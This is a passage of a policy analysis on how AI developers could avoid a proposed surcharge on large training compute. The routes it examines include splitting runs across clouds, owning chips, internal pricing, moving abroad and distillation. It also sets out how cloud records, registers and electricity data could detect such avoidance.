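The study's recommended way of counting compute also leaves a gap that our developer could use. A "mixture of experts" model sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. If a developer builds one from several existing models, the study recommends counting only the largest model's compute, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. Four models of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would then count as 2.5 × 10^26, not 10^27. The combined model would probably be worse than one trained as a whole, but the developer would pay no surcharge. The study acknowledges that this method could hide compute, and says regulators may have to add up the compute of all the models if developers abuse it.

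The study's tolerance for error is also too generous for a tax. Developers needn't track minor operations in detail if those operations together use less than 20 percent of the training compute. On a 10^27 FLOP project, that could leave up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP uncounted and $278 million of surcharge unpaid. The study was written for a rule that depends only on whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP, where such an omission hardly matters.

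### What a cloud company can see

A developer can also divide a run among accounts, subsidiaries or cloud companies instead of dividing it by time. This defeats a cloud tariff because the tariff depends on how much each customer uses. The 10^27 FLOP project takes about 694 million H100-hours, and the tariff would start at 347 million, so the developer could avoid it entirely by doing half the work on each of two clouds.

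The halves don't have to run at the same time, so the clouds don't need a fast connection. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and its checkpoint takes 16 bytes for each, the checkpoint is 32 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could move it in 43 minutes. The harder part is arranging enough chips on both clouds, but the biggest developers already rent from several companies.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud companies know about their customers, partly through six interviews with providers.

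| Information | Does the cloud collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | yes | much of it |
| Type of chips and hours of use | yes | hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | yes | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | some do | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | normally no | not applicable |

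The number of chips and the hours they run are enough to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run, but speed matters too. If our developer uses a new account for each 45-day stage, each account uses 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But each account also runs 161,000 H100s at a rate that would reach the threshold in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud providers to record both the speed and the total amount of computing.

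It is harder for a cloud to tell what the chips are doing. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. At that rate, if a cloud checked 1,000 large jobs and 20 were taxable training runs, the software would correctly flag 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

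Identifying large training runs has probably become harder since 2024. Heim and colleagues expected these runs to have steady chip use, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. Pretraining fits that description, but in reinforcement learning the model generates many answers and then learns from them, so part of the work resembles inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the distinction between training and use is disappearing, and that cloud providers can't measure how much of a chip each program uses when several share it.

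Chips with protected areas for confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove how much compute a run used without revealing its code or data. But nobody had fully tested this in commercial data centres when Heim and colleagues wrote. According to the 2025 study, the technology for checking training from start to finish is not yet available.

The legal basis for collecting such information in the United States has also changed. Heim and colleagues built on President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The export rule of November 2026 requires customer checks only at foreign data centres. A domestic charge would also need such checks, and would have to cover developers that hire another firm to do part of their training.

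### Matching customers across clouds

No cloud provider can tell from its own records alone that a firm has split a training run across several providers. If three providers each supply a third of a 10^27 FLOP run, each records about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP and correctly reports that its customer is below the threshold. Heim and colleagues call for standard reports that a regulator can combine. They compare the problem to "structuring", in which criminals break up a bank transfer so that no single payment is large enough to report.

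A government would be better placed than cloud providers to run the register, since Google shouldn't learn from it how much computing Anthropic buys from Amazon. Each entry would need to list the customer's ultimate parent company, the type and number of chips, and the dates of use.

A company's total computing use would still not reveal the size of its individual runs. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Judged by total use, every large developer would be far above the threshold, even if it only answered customers' requests. The register therefore also needs a project number for each block of chip-hours, which the developer declares and the cloud provider checks against what it can see. Records of data moving in and out would help show whether one provider continued work that another had started.

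### Checking declarations and finding missing runs

A developer can under-report the compute used in a run or not report the run at all. To check reported figures, *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that developers calculate each run's compute twice, once from the number of chips, hours of use and utilisation, and once from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In its comparison of 23 models, the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so it recommends using their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

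Because every unit of computing power has a price, two methods of estimating it can produce different surcharges even when a firm reports honestly. If one method gives 10 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 14 × 10^26, the surcharge is $694 million under the first and $1.25 billion under the second. At the geometric mean of 11.8 × 10^26, it is about $950 million.

The study treats a gap of more than a factor of ten between the methods as evidence of a violation. A developer that declared 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of 10^27 would understate it by only a factor of four. The developer also supplies the figures for both calculations, so it could make them agree. An independent check, such as electricity records, is therefore more useful. On H100s, the full run takes about 970 million kilowatt-hours, while the declared one would take about 240 million. The records could expose a difference that large if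 the site did little else.

The study suggests finding undeclared runs through customer checks at cloud companies, disclosure of large chip sales and a map of known clusters. Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters that could perform 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed. A developer with 90,000 H100s could have stayed below that threshold and still reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 161 days at 40 percent utilisation.

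A regulator could also test finished models and investigate any that seem too capable for their declared compute. This would wrongly flag some developers with unusually good algorithms, and Anthropic says algorithms account for more of its recent progress than compute does. Protecting whistleblowers may be more effective, since many employees would know if a company had hidden a run that used 161,000 chips for six months. European regulators would also need other governments' help, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

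### Owning the chips and setting internal prices

A firm that buys its own chips avoids a cloud tariff or a tax on cloud invoices, but would still pay an electricity tax or a charge on every FLOP. At New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100 equivalent, a cluster of 161,000 would cost $8 billion. The surcharge on one project is $694 million, but the cluster could run ten such projects in five years and save $6.9 billion in surcharges. Few companies could raise the money to buy one, so this way of avoiding the charges favours companies that already own large fleets, such as Google and Meta.

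A smaller change in the contract might also work, with the developer buying the chips and paying a landlord only for space, power and cooling. A tariff on rented chips would then not apply, even if the chips stayed in the same racks. The developer would still have to finance the chips and would lose money if they became outdated quickly. Co-location companies, which rent out this kind of space in data centres, already own 87 percent of Australia's data-centre capacity, according to an industry group quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

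A company that owns both the cloud and the developer can also reduce its tax by lowering the price one division charges the other. Suppose a government taxes internal use at 10 percent of its price. At $2 per H100-hour, the tax on the 10^27 FLOP project is $139 million. If the company sets an internal price of 20 cents, the tax falls to $13.9 million. The company as a whole loses nothing, because the lower price only moves money between its divisions. An outside developer can't do this as easily, though a cloud company that owned part of the developer could sell it cheap compute in exchange for more shares.

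Companies don't normally publish their internal prices, so it is hard to know how far they could reduce the tax by setting those prices low. Tax law deals with similar problems by requiring related companies to use the price that unrelated companies would pay. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates from market values where exact figures are missing, but compute has no single market price. The project's tax would be $163 million at $2.35 an hour, the SemiAnalysis figure for one-year contracts, and $768 million at Google's on-demand price of $11.06. A fixed charge per FLOP or per chip-hour would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the price of compute.

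### Moving abroad

Training is easier to move than most industries because the finished product is a file. A data centre that serves customers' requests should usually be fairly near them, but one that trains models can be almost anywhere with enough electricity. A firm that moved its training abroad would avoid any charge that applies only to chips inside the country.

Moving abroad saves a firm money only if the surcharges it avoids exceed the extra cost of a foreign site. If an $8 billion cluster costs 10 percent more to build abroad, the extra $800 million is more than the surcharge on one project but less than the surcharge on two. No firm would move abroad to avoid a charge as small as Virginia's electricity tax, which would come to about $6 million on the same project with GB300 chips.

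American companies were already planning large sites abroad in 2026. Google announced a $15 billion investment in AI and energy infrastructure for three data centres in Finland, and OpenAI is due to be the first major customer of a new data centre in Western Sydney from late 2027, if planners approve it, according to Information Age. Meta and Anthropic also have plans in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

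These plans show that companies can build abroad, but not that a compute charge would make them do so. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) mentions other reasons to go, such as local data-storage rules, reliability and faster service for distant customers. It also cites a count by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, that found voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures. A charge on training would add to this pressure to leave.

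Firms that build abroad may struggle to win public support. A planned site in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant, drew almost 600 public submissions, only two of which expressed outright support. In November 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to an Associated Press report on WOKV. If the House agrees, building in the United States should become easier.

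A government could also charge for a model when its developer offers it to customers in the country, wherever the training took place. That would remove most of the advantage of training a commercial model abroad. The charge would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own research, and the tax office would have to trust or check records from foreign data centres.

### Trump's threatened tax on building abroad

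President Trump suggested a more direct deterrent on 20 November 2026, when he said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he hadn't yet told his officials about the idea. Trump gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and didn't explain how the tax would work. He said he would not allow Google's project in Finland.

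The legal basis is also unclear. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump didn't say which authority he would use.

A tax of 20 percent of construction costs would come to $1.6 billion on the $8 billion cluster, more than twice the surcharge that the developer avoids on one project. That would discourage moving abroad for a single project, though a developer that expected to run ten might still go. But the tax would depend on a data centre's location rather than its use, so a site in Finland that only served Finnish customers would be taxed as heavily as one that trained the largest models.

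Much would depend on whether the tax covered leased sites, which Information Age says Trump left open. If leased sites were exempt, an Australian company could build the data centre and rent it to an American developer. If they were taxed, American companies might struggle to serve customers whose governments want data kept at home. Trump justified the tax by citing competition with China rather than the size of training runs, and the tax alone would not make a large run in Texas more expensive.

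### Doing the work in another form

Developers can also move compute into work the charge doesn't cover. Under the Joint Research Centre study's rules, the developer of the project with 6 × 10^26 FLOP of countable training could avoid the remaining $139 million surcharge by replacing 10^26 FLOP of that training with synthetic data generation. It would still pay for the chips, and the extra data might improve the model less than the lost training would have.

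A developer can hide much more computing power through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. It could train a 10^27 FLOP teacher abroad and use 10^26 FLOP at home to train a smaller student. A rule would restore the charge if it counted the computing power used to train the teacher, not just to run it, and if the tax office could find out about that training. The student would probably be weaker, but the developer would still have the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to improve V3, which shows that distillation works.

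If the charge covers only pretraining, a developer can do more of its training afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. But it adds that small models still seem less able than large ones to reason across many subjects. Charging for later training at the same rate would remove the incentive to relabel pretraining as later training, but developers would still have an incentive to look for improvements that need little compute.

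A developer could also train a smaller model and use more inference, letting the model work longer on each request. Training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27 would save $694 million of compute and $694 million of surcharge. If the developer previously spent $2 billion a year on inference and now needs 50 percent more to match the larger model's answers, the extra $1 billion a year would cancel out the savings in less than 17 months. A tax on all compute would reduce this advantage because it would also apply to the extra inference.

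Whether such a response defeats the charge depends on what the government wanted:

| Response | Compute for training | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one run as four, owning chips, moving abroad | unchanged | unchanged |
| Training a smaller model | falls | probably falls |
| Training a smaller model and using more inference | falls | similar on some tasks, at a higher cost per answer |
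| Finding better algorithms | falls | may be unchanged |

The responses in the top row defeat the charge whatever its purpose. A charge on large runs is supposed to encourage firms to train smaller models. A government worried about cheap, widespread use of powerful AI may also accept more inference, since it makes each answer cost more. More inference is less acceptable if the danger comes from a developer using its best model internally, where a few expensive answers could matter greatly. Better algorithms defeat the charge only if its purpose is to restrain capabilities.

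Even a developer that trains a smaller model may not use less compute overall. If it has already leased enough chips for the 10^27 FLOP run and stops halfway, it has about 347 million H100-hours left. It could sell them, use them to serve more customers, or run experiments. If the experiments led to an algorithm twice as efficient, its next 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model as capable as the one it gave up.
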